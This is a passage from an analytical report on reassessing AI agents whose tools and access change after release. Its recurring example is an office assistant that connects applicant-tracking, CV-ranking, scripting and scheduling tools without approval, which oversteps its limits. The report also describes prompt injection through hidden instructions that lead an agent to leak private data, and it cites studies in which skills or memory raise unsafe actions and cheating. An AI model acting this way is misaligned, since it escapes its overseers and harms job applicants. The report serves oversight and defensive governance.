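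| Autonomy and authority | Level of autonomy, approval steps, emergency stop | Three additions had no approval |
| Links with other agents | Delegation, shared memory | Relevant if an outside service is itself an agent |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, calls, approvals and memory | Whether anyone could reconstruct day 25 |
| Provenance | Who or what created the record, when, any signature | Whether the record predates the changes |

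A program turns the record into a score out of 100 using six inputs: the agent's autonomy, the risk level of its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, the persistence of its memory and the weakness of its governance. Governance is weak if, for example, a powerful tool has no approval step or nobody keeps logs. The 13 open-source agents in the study averaged 53.5. AutoGPT scored highest, with 71.0, and was the only one in the "High" band.

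The score is better for deciding which agents to examine first than for approving any of them. A second scoring method ranked the agents in a similar order (a correlation of 0.73) but gave them the same label in only 46% of cases. The score also depends only on the most dangerous tool, so once the assistant could write to applicants' records, adding an equally risky tool might not raise its score.

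Dutta and Moharir also used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as leaked memory or misused credentials, to check whether a record contained the fields a reviewer would need in order to notice each kind of risk. AgentRiskBOM covered every category that applied to the 13 agents, while records resembling an ordinary software list covered 10.5% and those resembling a list for AI models covered 20.9%. The low scores show that the older lists contain little about an agent's authority, but AgentRiskBOM's full coverage is unsurprising because the same researchers chose both the fields and the scenarios.

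In the test most relevant to later changes, the researchers made up to three random edits to each agent's record, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, switching off logging or removing an approval step. Their comparison program found all 33 edits and classified each correctly. But they edited the records rather than running agents, so every change was in the data the program compared.

The limitation is easier to see in symbols. Let *D₀* be the tools declared at the assessment, *D₁* the tools declared now and *A₁* the tools the agent actually has. Writing X − Y for everything in X that is not in Y:

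declared additions = D₁ − D₀

undeclared tools = A₁ − D₁

The program calculates the first line, but comparing two declarations cannot produce the second, because neither contains *A₁*. If the assistant connects a service and nobody updates the record, *D₁* equals *D₀* and the program reports no change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. The result is still useful in practice because it shows that once an agent's authority is in a structured record, software can do the comparison and people can concentrate on the differences.

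### Comparing the agent with its assessed version

A provider can combine these formats in a six-step procedure.

1. The harness takes a snapshot. It fetches every server's full tool list using the agent's own accounts, then adds the accounts and their permissions, saved programs and skills, approval settings and the model version. It should record each server's web address as well, because MCP does not guarantee that server names are unique.
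2. The harness computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the snapshot changes. It makes one for each tool and one for the whole manifest, and stores them where the agent cannot edit them.
3. Software compares the snapshot with the version that the provider assessed, not just with the previous snapshot.
4. Fixed rules sort the differences. A corrected spelling mistake might pass automatically, while a new account goes to a person. Which differences should reopen the assessment is a separate decision.
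5. A reviewer sees the old and new entries side by side and accepts or rejects the change. Until then, the harness blocks the new or altered tool.
6. Software checks the manifest against the tools the agent called, the addresses it contacted and the keys it used, as far as the provider or deployer can see them. Anything that is missing from the manifest also goes to the reviewer.

The second step is easy to get wrong. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a check that wrongly reported 34 of 781 stored verdicts as out of date because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other did not. The provider should therefore put every snapshot into the same order and layout before hashing it, as A2A requires for signed cards.

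Bharti's figures also help in deciding when to check. He followed the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, but re-checking the short registry descriptions of the 5% with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. He recommends checking a description whenever its hash changes and the whole catalogue periodically. The same approach would suit an agent's manifest, although his data do not include the definitions of individual tools.

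The final step partly makes up for the weakness of declarations, but it only finds tools that the agent uses. If the assistant connects a payment service on day 50 and first calls it on day 90, this step misses the service for 40 days. The harness should therefore also check its own settings and stored keys.

### The assistant's manifest at release and on day 40

The manifest below includes the four kinds of information that the standard formats lack. It had only the first four rows at release and all eight on day 40.

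| Tool | Account | Data | Write access | Who approved it | Can someone undo its effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Office account | Colleagues' appointments | Yes | Provider | Yes, mostly |
| Document search | Office account | Office documents | No | Provider | Nothing to undo |
| Mail reading | Office account | Employees' mail | No | Provider | Nothing to undo |
| Web search | None | Search terms | No | Provider | Not once the terms have gone out |
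| Applicant-tracking system | HR account | Applicants' records | Yes | HR | Yes, until a rejection goes out |
| CV-ranking service | None | Applicants' CVs | No | Nobody | No, the service already has the CVs |
| Script that picks interviewees | None | Rankings | No | Nobody | Yes, until invitations go out |
| Scheduling service | Account the assistant opened | Names, email addresses, interview times | Yes | Nobody | Bookings yes, emails no |

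Let *T* be the set of tools, *W* the tools with write access and *K* the accounts, with the day as a subscript:

T₄₀ − T₀ = {applicant tracking, CV ranking, interview script, scheduling}, so |T| rises from 4 to 8

W₄₀ − W₀ = {applicant tracking, scheduling}, so |W| rises from 1 to 3

K₄₀ − K₀ = {HR account, scheduling account}, so |K| rises from 1 to 3

Nothing has disappeared from any of the sets. The counts would be enough to get a reviewer's attention, but they are a poor guide to which changes matter. The ranking service and the script add nothing to *W* or *K*, yet they are the tools that judge applicants. Only the other columns show that these tools handle applicants' data and that nobody approved them.

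The manifest should also list the functions built into the harness that add services, run scripts and store keys. A comparison would not reveal them, because they were already there at release. If the assistant has learned from a manager to avoid applicants with career gaps, the change would appear only if the snapshot included the assistant's memory.

### Tools that do not match their descriptions

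A manifest copied from a server's own descriptions will repeat any mistakes in them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. About a quarter of the mismatches were undisclosed side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking the user before submitting a financial order but submitted it without asking.

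Shi and colleagues used a language model to judge the mismatches, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96.75% of a sample of 400 real tools, so the overall rate is credible. However, that rate includes mismatches that don't make a tool dangerous. The most common mistake was claiming functions that the code lacked, which usually just makes a task fail. It becomes a safety problem when the missing function is a safeguard, as with the financial order.

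This method needs the source code, which the assistant's provider probably cannot get for an outside ranking service. The provider could instead send the service fictional CVs and check whether the results match the description. That would not reveal whether the service keeps the CVs, so the provider would still need a contractual promise about that.

### Descriptions that change after approval

A description may also be accurate when reviewed but wrong later. *MCP-38* describes a "rug pull", in which a server passes a security review and its owner then replaces a tool's description or code with a harmful version. According to the catalogue, harnesses did not warn users when a definition changed.

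*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry. Between versions, 51.1% changed what they advertised, and 40.6% did so without changing any identifier, for instance by rewriting a description. In 4.2% of cases, the server kept its registered name but sent users to a different web host. A provider that approved tools by server name would not notice this change.

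Kraishan examined published records and code but did not run the servers, so many of these changes may have been ordinary maintenance. Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding in an automated security scan, although hand checks confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scan's findings. Kraishan's figures are higher than Bharti's partly because Kraishan covered almost a year and included only servers with more than one version.

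None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains tool definitions, so comparing registry entries cannot show that a tool has changed. The harness has to fetch the definitions from the server. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that, of the tools in the first versions it studied, 32.5% had been modified by the latest version and 22.1% had been withdrawn. A matching hash proves only that the description is the same, because the owner of an outside service can replace the code behind a tool without changing its description.

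### Tools that no server lists

The assistant's interview script has no server, so it would never appear in an MCP tool list. The harness can search the workspace for saved programs and add a hash of each one to the manifest. Agents can write many throwaway files, so it makes sense to record only those that remain after the task. Temporary scripts still need limits while they run, because they can send out a CV too.

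Accounts that an agent opens in a browser are just as easy to miss, because the browser's entry stays the same. To find them, the harness would have to look for new stored keys, saved logins and unfamiliar addresses in its network records.

### Tools that are risky in combination

A reviewer who considers each tool separately can mistake a dangerous agent for a safe one, even if the manifest is accurate. In their blog post, the maintainers discuss what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that lead an agent with all three to find private data and send it to the attacker. The maintainers conclude that the risk depends on all the tools in a session, so hints about one tool cannot capture it.

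A manifest makes this combination easy to check if it has a yes-or-no field for each of the three conditions. The check should alert the reviewer when each condition has at least one "yes", even if the answers belong to different tools.

The assistant probably met all three conditions at release. It could read private mail and documents, it could encounter hidden instructions in mail and on the web, and it could send information out in a calendar invitation to an outside address. A program that looked only for differences would have found no new combination on day 40, even though the ranking and scheduling services had given the assistant two more ways to send data out. The provider needs to apply the rule to the whole manifest, starting with the version it is about to assess.

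Unfair hiring needs another rule, because it can happen without an attacker or a data leak. The rule could alert a reviewer whenever an agent has both a tool that evaluates people and a tool that acts on the result. It would have alerted a reviewer on day 25, when the assistant gained the ranking service and could already write to an applicant-tracking system.

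## Choosing the events that reopen an assessment

Most differences between an agent and its assessed version don't matter. The provider and the deployer have to decide in advance which ones require a new risk assessment. A re-assessment trigger can be a listed event, a measured threshold, a fixed date, an accumulation of small changes or an incident. Each kind misses changes that another would catch, so a workable set has to combine several.

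### Listed events

The simplest trigger is a list of changes that always reopen the assessment, such as a new type of tool, new write access, a new account or a new class of data. The harness is usually best placed to detect them because it loads the tools and stores the keys.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that organisations define which events trigger a change review. Its examples are technical changes (a new model or a modified tool), changes in the business context, anomalous or worse performance, and new regulatory requirements. The organisation then sorts each change by risk. A minor change, such as a refined prompt, may get a light review. A material change, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full governance review, and a critical change affecting high-stakes decisions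 may need an immediate new risk assessment.

These examples would cover the HR department's new use of the office assistant, which a purely technical list might miss. The risk classes are harder to apply because IMDA does not say which class a new tool belongs in. People could disagree about whether the CV-ranking service is minor or critical, depending on whether they are thinking about the software or the applicants. A company should therefore write its own examples for each class, starting with tools its agent could plausibly acquire.

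One of IMDA's case studies describes a working product in which specific events trigger checks. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, runs a trust check when a user connects a new MCP server. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for permission again. Tencent gives no figures for how often these checks stop a harmful change.

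A list of reopening events misses any change nobody anticipated, especially a new use of existing access, so it should also include the removal of an approval step. X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, keeps a person in charge of shortlisting and final selection. If a customer removed those checks, the risk would rise even if the agent gained no new tools.

False alarms come mainly from drawing the categories too finely, for instance by counting every temporary script as a new tool.

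A listed event can also be a combination of conditions. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority's guidance on agents, published on 18 February 2026, adopts a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should do no more than two of these at once: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action affecting individuals. This resembles the lethal trifecta, but the third condition is acting on people rather than sending data out, so the rule covers unfair hiring as well as data theft.

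Used as a trigger, the rule reopens the assessment when an agent acquires the last of the three properties or loses its human oversight. The assistant arguably had all three at release, because it could read private mail, search the web and change colleagues' calendars. On a narrower reading of "affecting individuals", it acquired the third only on day 10, when it gained write access to applicants' records. Before release, the assessor needs to decide which reading applies, or people will argue about whether the trigger has already been met.

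### Changes in risk under data protection law

Article 35(11) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains a broader trigger. Because the company using the assistant decides why and how to process personal data, it must review its data protection impact assessment, where necessary, at least when the risk of the processing changes. This duty does not depend on the AI Act's risk classes, so it can apply to an agent that never had a conformity assessment.

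If the company had assessed the assistant as a calendar and search tool, the arrival of applicants' records on day 10 would be a good reason to review that assessment. Sending CVs to an unknown service on day 25 would be a stronger reason. If the company had never assessed the assistant, it would probably need to do so, because the GDPR requires an assessment for processing likely to put people at high risk.

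The duty to review a risk when it changes is somewhat circular, since the company has to notice the change before it knows that a review is due. More specific conditions can help. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish authority wants agents' memory to be separate for each user and processing activity, subject to strict retention periods, and erasable. A company could list breaches of these conditions as events that require a review, such as an agent reusing memories from recruitment in another task.

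ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard on assessing how AI systems affect people and society, also recommends revisiting the assessment during a system's life. It leaves each organisation to choose the timing and thresholds, so it can help a company design the review but does not settle whether a particular ranking service should trigger one.

### Measured thresholds

A measured threshold can catch changes that no list includes, such as a bias the assistant has learned from a manager's corrections. Nannini and colleagues make it part of the minimum arrangement they consider viable for a high-risk agent:

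- the provider saves versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals;
- it continuously compares measures of the agent's behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment;
- software detects drift beyond a set threshold and triggers a re-assessment;
- a written procedure guides the decision on whether the change is a substantial modification.

The last part is useful because it treats a crossed threshold as a sign that something needs attention, and then leaves a person to decide what it means in law.

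The provider, or whoever else holds the logs, has to do the measuring. This is difficult because an agent's behaviour varies even when nothing has changed. Nannini and colleagues warn that a provider cannot distinguish drift from normal variation unless it can replay how the agent chose its tools, updated its memory and applied its policies. They don't suggest values for the thresholds.

Trigger values are hard to choose because reducing false alarms can also make real changes easier to miss. Suppose recruiters normally correct 10% of an agent's comparisons of applicants, and the company starts a review whenever they correct more than 15% in a week. With 50 comparisons a week, chance alone would set off the trigger in about 12% of weeks, or roughly once every two months. If the company waits for two high weeks in a row, the probability of a false alarm falls to about 1.5% for any given pair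 of weeks. But if the true rate doubled to 20%, a given pair of weeks would set off the trigger only 66% of the time. With 500 comparisons a week, false alarms would almost disappear even if one high week were enough to start a review. A provider could pool data from small customers to get a larger sample, but only if their agents still had similar tools.

Akhtyamov used a rule of this kind in one version of the credit-screening simulation. The system looked for a replacement check when the visible share of false alarms rose by 5 percentage points in two consecutive windows of 500 cases. This rule depends on errors that people can see, so it would not have triggered in the runs where an agent without an admission test missed most cases but raised few false alarms.

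A tight threshold can also reject improvements. In the simulation, a 0.5% limit on new errors did this because random mistakes were counted as harm. Akhtyamov proposes scaling the limit to the random error expected in the cases that a change affects, which is sensible, but Akhtyamov has not yet tested it.

The assistant did no recruitment work at release, so nobody has a baseline for how well it ranks applicants.

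### Fixed dates

A scheduled review works even if nobody has noticed a change, provided a named person is responsible for doing it. However, it can't catch a change until the next review date, and many reviews will find nothing. With a review every 90 days, the company would discover the assistant's four changes 50 to 80 days after they happened. With a review every two weeks, it would discover each of them within ten days, but would have to do 26 reviews a year.

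The right interval depends on how long a mistake can go uncorrected without doing much harm. Dayos, another company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for internal IT requests and audits a sample of the fully automated ones every two weeks. These are simple requests, such as password resets, and make up about 60% of the total. Dayos can reverse any of them, so finding a mistake two weeks late does little damage. An engineer must approve the agent's work on harder requests, and the agent may not change permissions. A two-week delay would be much worse in recruitment, because an applicant whom the assistant wrongly passed over may have lost the job by then.

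Guidance from 2011 shaped how American banks checked the statistical models they used for lending and other decisions. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it led to heavy spending on periodic validation, and banks and regulators came to think it was being applied more prescriptively than intended. Three regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no fixed interval for validation. The frequency depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. Banks should also consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original use, which is the trigger the assistant needed on day 10.

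### The gap in American bank guidance

A footnote in this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and directs banks to base their controls on their own risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for banks still apply, so agents are not exempt. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Both are right, since a bank must manage the risk of an agent that gains access to payments, but the guidance does not help it decide when to reassess the agent.

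The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned in July. Akhtyamov found no American supervisory template for controlling changes in agentic systems. Even if SR 26-2 had covered agents, its force would have been limited, because the Federal Reserve does not treat it as enforceable and expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

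### Accumulated small changes

In a paper for CERRE, Schnurr proposes periodically checking whether a long series of updates that each seem minor adds up to a substantial modification. He wants routine changes to stay outside the regime, but suggests the check in case a permissive approach to single updates undermines the rules. He acknowledges that it would add to the compliance burden, and he doesn't specify how often it should happen or who should do it.

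This comparison requires both the assessed version and a complete log. Even with both, the log may not show updates that the owner of an outside service makes to its software.

A company could start the check after, say, three logged changes. This is easy to automate but crude, because three room-booking tools would count as much as a ranking service, an interview script and a scheduling account. Staff could also avoid the trigger by logging several changes as one.

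Asking whether the agent can now complete a task that it could not complete at release is more informative than counting changes. By day 25, the assistant could read an application, have it ranked and alter the applicant's record, so asking this question would have led to a review a week before the third change. The count is still useful as a backup when reviewers overlook such a combination of steps.

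### Incidents

An incident is the strongest evidence that an assessment has failed, but it comes late. The first person to notice may be outside the company, such as an applicant who receives someone else's interview invitation. Unfair rankings may never cause a visible incident, because applicants cannot compare their treatment with other people's. Some apparent incidents are false alarms, such as a complaint from an unsuitable applicant about a fair decision.

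Near misses can give earlier warning. IMDA suggests alerts when an agent attempts unauthorised access or calls a tool too many times within a set period. Less serious alerts can wait for a scheduled review. More serious ones may require a temporary halt until a person has examined the problem, and a catastrophic malfunction may require shutting down the agent and switching to a fallback. Matching the response to the severity makes sensitive alerts practical, because a false alarm need not stop anyone's work.

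### When the triggers would fire for the assistant

For the next table, we assume that the harness can observe every listed event, that nobody acts on earlier alerts, and that an applicant complains on day 90.

| Trigger | 1. Applicant-tracking system | 2. CV-ranking service | 3. Interview script | 4. Scheduling service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New type of tool | Day 10 | Day 25 | Day 32, if saved scripts count | No, if it counts as a calendar tool |
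| New write access | Day 10 | No | No | Day 40 |
| New account or key | Day 10 | No | No | Day 40 |
| New class of data | Day 10 | No | No | No |
| New outside recipient of personal data | No | Day 25 | No | Day 40 |
| Tool that judges people | No | Day 25 | Day 32 | No |
| Rule of 2 | Day 10 at the latest | Already fired | Already fired | Already fired |
| Measured threshold | No baseline | No baseline | No baseline | No baseline |
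| Review every 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Three changes since release | No | No | Day 32 | Already fired |
| Incident | No | Day 90 | Day 90 | No |

The ranking service and the script affect applicants most, but a security team that watches only for the obvious changes, write access and new accounts, would miss both. The trigger for tools used to judge people covers them. To apply it, someone must classify each tool by what its results are used for, which is harder when the tool has a vague name such as "process".

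The model developers' triggers and those in the EU Code of Practice would probably not fire for any of the four changes, so the company and the provider need their own triggers.

### A set with three outcomes

A trigger need not reopen the whole assessment. The set below has three outcomes, with illustrative deadlines.

| Outcome | What happens | Which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The harness records the change, and the agent can use the tool immediately | A tool within the range approved in advance, a temporary script that sends nothing out, the removal of a tool |
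| Review | The agent keeps working while a named person checks the change within five working days | Read-only access to data the agent already handles, a reworded description from a supplier under contract, a crossed threshold, a third logged change, the 90-day date |
| Suspend the new access | The harness blocks the addition until a reviewer decides, within two working days if possible | Other new write access, accounts or keys, a new class of data or outside recipient, any tool that judges people, any lasting addition that the agent made itself, the removal of an approval step, an incident involving recent access |

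If a change fits more than one row, the stricter outcome applies. The exception is a tool within the approved range, which the provider has already tested, so the harness only logs it.

The manifest procedure described earlier blocks every difference that goes to a reviewer, but this set of events is less strict about a few low-risk changes. One risk is that a dishonest supplier could exploit a reworded description for up to five days, so descriptions from unknown suppliers should lead to suspension.

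All four of the assistant's changes would lead to suspension. On day 10, the reviewer would check the applicant-tracking system against the provider's terms, find that they exclude recruitment, and probably refuse the connection. The set is less strict with ordinary office work. The assistant could start using a room-booking tool from the approved catalogue at once, and nobody would lose access to the calendar if its supplier corrected the tool's description.

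The reviewer can accept a change, accept it with limits, refuse it or call for a full assessment. For a high-risk agent, the reviewer must also record whether the change is a substantial modification.

### Whether suspension would stop useful work

HR connected the applicant-tracking system because it had a use for it, and a two-day wait for review could delay interviews. If reviews regularly took weeks, staff might move the work to personal accounts, where the company would have no log of it. This would be a serious problem, because the company could end up knowing less about the work than if it had no review process.

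Suspending only the new access avoids most of the disruption, because the four original tools keep working. In urgent cases, the company can follow the Federal Reserve's guidance, which accepts that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Similarly, if the provider had permitted recruitment, a reviewer could give the assistant read-only access to one vacancy for a week. Provisional access suits only reversible changes. It would not work for the CV-ranking service, because the company cannot take back CVs it has already sent.

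If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to a deputy and the access should stay blocked. With automatic approval after two days, the busiest reviewers would let through the most tools without review. IMDA recommends refusing by default when human supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, started with tight limits. It first gave coding agents only to its own staff and did not let the agents connect to MCP servers. In a second phase, it began letting developers connect to approved servers, starting with the design tool Figma. It also simplified the technical set-up and let agents run some commands in a sandbox without asking each time. The case study shows that a large organisation found such limits practical, but it doesn't measure how much work they delayed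 or how much harm they prevented.

### Whether reviewers would approve by habit

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval more often than new users do, which is a reason to expect habit to weaken any approval system. But those users faced frequent small decisions. With this set of events, the company would make four decisions in 40 days, few enough to consider each one properly.

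If the provider had 1,000 customers with similar agents and reviewed every suspended change itself, it would face about 100 decisions a day. It should instead examine each common tool once, add it to the approved catalogue or ban it, and leave each company to judge only its own use of the tool.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers approve actions without checking them. These measures work best with many decisions. If a reviewer accepts all four requests in 40 days, the company can learn almost nothing from the rate, because the requests may have been reasonable. The company could instead occasionally submit a test request that the reviewer ought to refuse, such as one for a "calendar" tool that asks for access to applicants' records.

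Reviewers should also have to write down whom the new tool affects and which part of the purpose statement covers it. Nannini and colleagues want a record of each notification, the person's decision and the reasons for it. Such records make a careless approval easier to find later, although a reviewer can copy and paste reasons.

The choice of reviewer matters more than the form. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. An HR manager who approves a request from HR lacks independence, and a junior IT administrator may lack the standing to refuse a director. If a small company has nobody who meets all three conditions, the provider could supply a second reviewer.

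Some additions should be blocked automatically rather than left to a reviewer. For example, the assistant's provider excludes recruitment in its terms, so its harness could block every known tool that ranks applicants and not let customers override the block.

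## Testing the agent again after a change

When a reviewer calls for a full assessment, someone has to run the changed agent and see what it does. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) separate this testing from risk assessment, which identifies the possible harms and sets how much of each is acceptable. Tests then show whether and how often those harms occur. They also say that the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their systems but gives little guidance on how. The office assistant's provider would therefore have to decide which old results to keep and how many new runs to do.

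### What added skills do to performance

Researchers usually measure the effect of an addition to an agent by running the same task with and without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) did this for skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills chosen by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points across combinations. On 13 tasks, the agents did worse with the skills, often because a skill prescribed a heavier method than the task needed.

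Li and colleagues also had agents on three of the combinations write their own skills first. These agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. The assistant wrote its own interview script, so its provider should not assume that a self-made tool is an improvement.

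Other additions make almost no difference. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills, each on ten tasks in four set-ups, for a total of 3,920 pairs of runs. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the skills had no statistically significant effect. Ten tasks per skill is a small sample, so some of the 92 may have had effects the study could not detect. One skill lowered the score by 17 points because agents followed its templates instead of the task's explicit instructions. The gains in SkillsBench are larger partly because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

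A result from one set-up may not hold in another. Han and colleagues report that 40 of the 98 skills changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the same model ran in a different harness. About half would switch by chance if the skills had no effect, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The SkillsBench averages are stronger evidence. The model Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in one harness and 11.1 in another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that on 36.78% of tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine set-ups they compared and hurt others. A provider should therefore test the agent in the harness its customers use. It should also let the agent choose from its whole skill library, because most existing evidence, according to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), comes from agents with no memory and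 a hand-picked skill.

### What added skills, tools and memory do to safety

A change that makes an agent better at harmless tasks may also make it better at harmful ones. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models the same requests with and without ordinary, well-meant skills. With the skills, success on harmless tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. On harmful requests, the share of runs with an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points, from 43.1% to 53.4%. When the researchers replaced the skills with unrelated text of the same length, the share was 39.1%, so the longer input does not explain the increase.

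For one of the models, 50 of the 151 runs that had been safe without skills became unsafe with them, while 11 of the 165 that had been unsafe became safe. All the requests in the experiment were harmful, and the models were small or medium-sized. The experiment shows that skills can make misuse easier, but not how often an agent with new skills would cause harm during ordinary office work.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that gather their own memories and tools. In one experiment, a coding agent wrote down strategies during three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% once its strategies were added to the input. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

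In another experiment, eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and a flaw in that tool could cause a security problem in the second. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, so self-made tools are often unsafe. How much risk they add is unknown, because Shao and colleagues did not run the same tasks with agents that wrote no tools. Agents were also poor at checking other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular public projects, and the most careful model refused to turn the project into a tool in only 7.28% of 371 cases. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

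The models in that study are now old, but some newer ones show similar effects. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests involving images when it had no tools and 18.1% when it did. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to skip it later on high-stakes tasks too. On one benchmark, stronger Claude models cheated more when they had memory. The researchers designed some of these scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so the results can't be used to estimate how often those effects occur in practice.

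### Working out which old results still hold

Repeating every test after every change would discard evidence that is still valid. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, propose a way to find that evidence in the logs of an agent's past runs. In their main example, an agent works at the command line while a second model scores the risk of each command. A gate then handles the command according to its score. The original gate let every command through, and the researchers wanted to predict the effect of stricter gates.

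Their program goes through each logged run and applies the new rule to the recorded inputs, stopping at the first step where the new system would act differently. What happens next depends on the run:

- If the old and new systems never differ, the logged outcome still holds.
- If the new gate would end the run, any harm before that point still counts, and the organisation states in advance how it values a stopped run.
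- If the new gate would refuse the command and let the agent try something else, the log cannot show what the agent would do. The organisation can look for similar logged cases, rerun the task from a saved copy of the agent's state, or report a range.

The range comes from a simple sum. Let *q* be the share of all runs in which the log already establishes harm, *m* the share it leaves open, and *p* the unknown rate of harm among the open runs:

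total harm = q + m × p

Since *p* must be between 0 and 1, the total is between *q* and *q + m*.

The method assumes that nothing changes except what was declared, so the model, the other tools and the users stay the same. It also assumes that the agent does not know about the change in advance. The log has to contain everything the old and new rules depend on, and a run restarted from a saved state has to behave as the live run would have. The organisation cannot prove the first two assumptions from a log, so it has to justify them in some other way.

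Zhao and colleagues tested two gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They would approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and that the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm according to 7,200 logged runs alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Harm after targeted reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
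| Harm in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

Both ranges in the first row include 25%, so even 7,200 logged runs could not settle either decision. The researchers then reran only the tasks in which a gate would have refused a command, for a total of 3,961 runs. These reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests. They took half as many agent calls as a live test just large enough to settle both decisions. However, that comparison leaves out the calls used to produce the original log, and the researchers worked out the size of that live test afterwards.

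Missing details in a log can weaken the safety guarantee it supports. For a gate that ends runs, 300 logged runs were enough to certify that harm would occur in at most 6.4% of cases, provided the log recorded the step at which each harm happened. Without that detail, the certified limit rose to 15.9%, because nobody could tell whether the gate would have acted before or after the harm. The assistant's log should likewise show whether a CV had already left the company when the harness blocked a tool.

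The experiments used open models from one family, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, in a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline office. A fixed set of mechanical rules defined harm. The figures may be quite different for an office agent, but the division into settled and open runs should still be useful.

### Why a new tool leaves so much open

None of these experiments added a tool. Adding one is a harder case because the harness usually puts the new tool's description into the model's input before the first step. Every choice the agent makes then depends on text that was absent from the old runs, even if the agent never calls the tool. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that the format of tool descriptions is one cause of weaker safety in agents.

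The closest case to a changed tool description that Zhao and colleagues studied is a change of model. The original model reproduced all 99 logged runs when given the same inputs and random seeds, but the new model reproduced none, so the old log did not establish how the agent would behave after the change. Changing a tool description is a smaller change than replacing the model, but the log does not show how much smaller.

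More evidence stays valid after a change if the harness loads a tool only when the agent searches for one. Suppose the assistant's provider has logs of 1,000 tasks, and the assistant never searched for a tool in 850 of them. The outcomes of those 850 tasks are still valid. If two of them involved harm, the overall rate of harm is between 0.2% and 15.2%, depending on the other 150 tasks. A provider that accepts no more than 1% would still have to rerun those 150.

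Removing access is much easier to assess. If the harness ends a task whenever the assistant tries to change an applicant's record, the old logs are enough to work out the result of every task, as long as they show when each attempt and each harm occurred. This is a good reason to test broad access in a sandbox first and narrow it later. Zhao and colleagues also advise logging runs under the most permissive gate that is safe and using replay to assess stricter ones.

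Results that don't depend on the model also remain valid. For example, a new ranking tool does not affect the provider's earlier check that the calendar service stores bookings correctly. Choosing which tests to repeat is harder for the agent as a whole. Programmers can often trace which parts of ordinary software a change affects, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that a change to an agent does not directly show which test questions it affects. If the provider cannot repeat the whole set, repeating a random sample is safer than repeating only the questions that mention the new tool.

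### How many runs are enough

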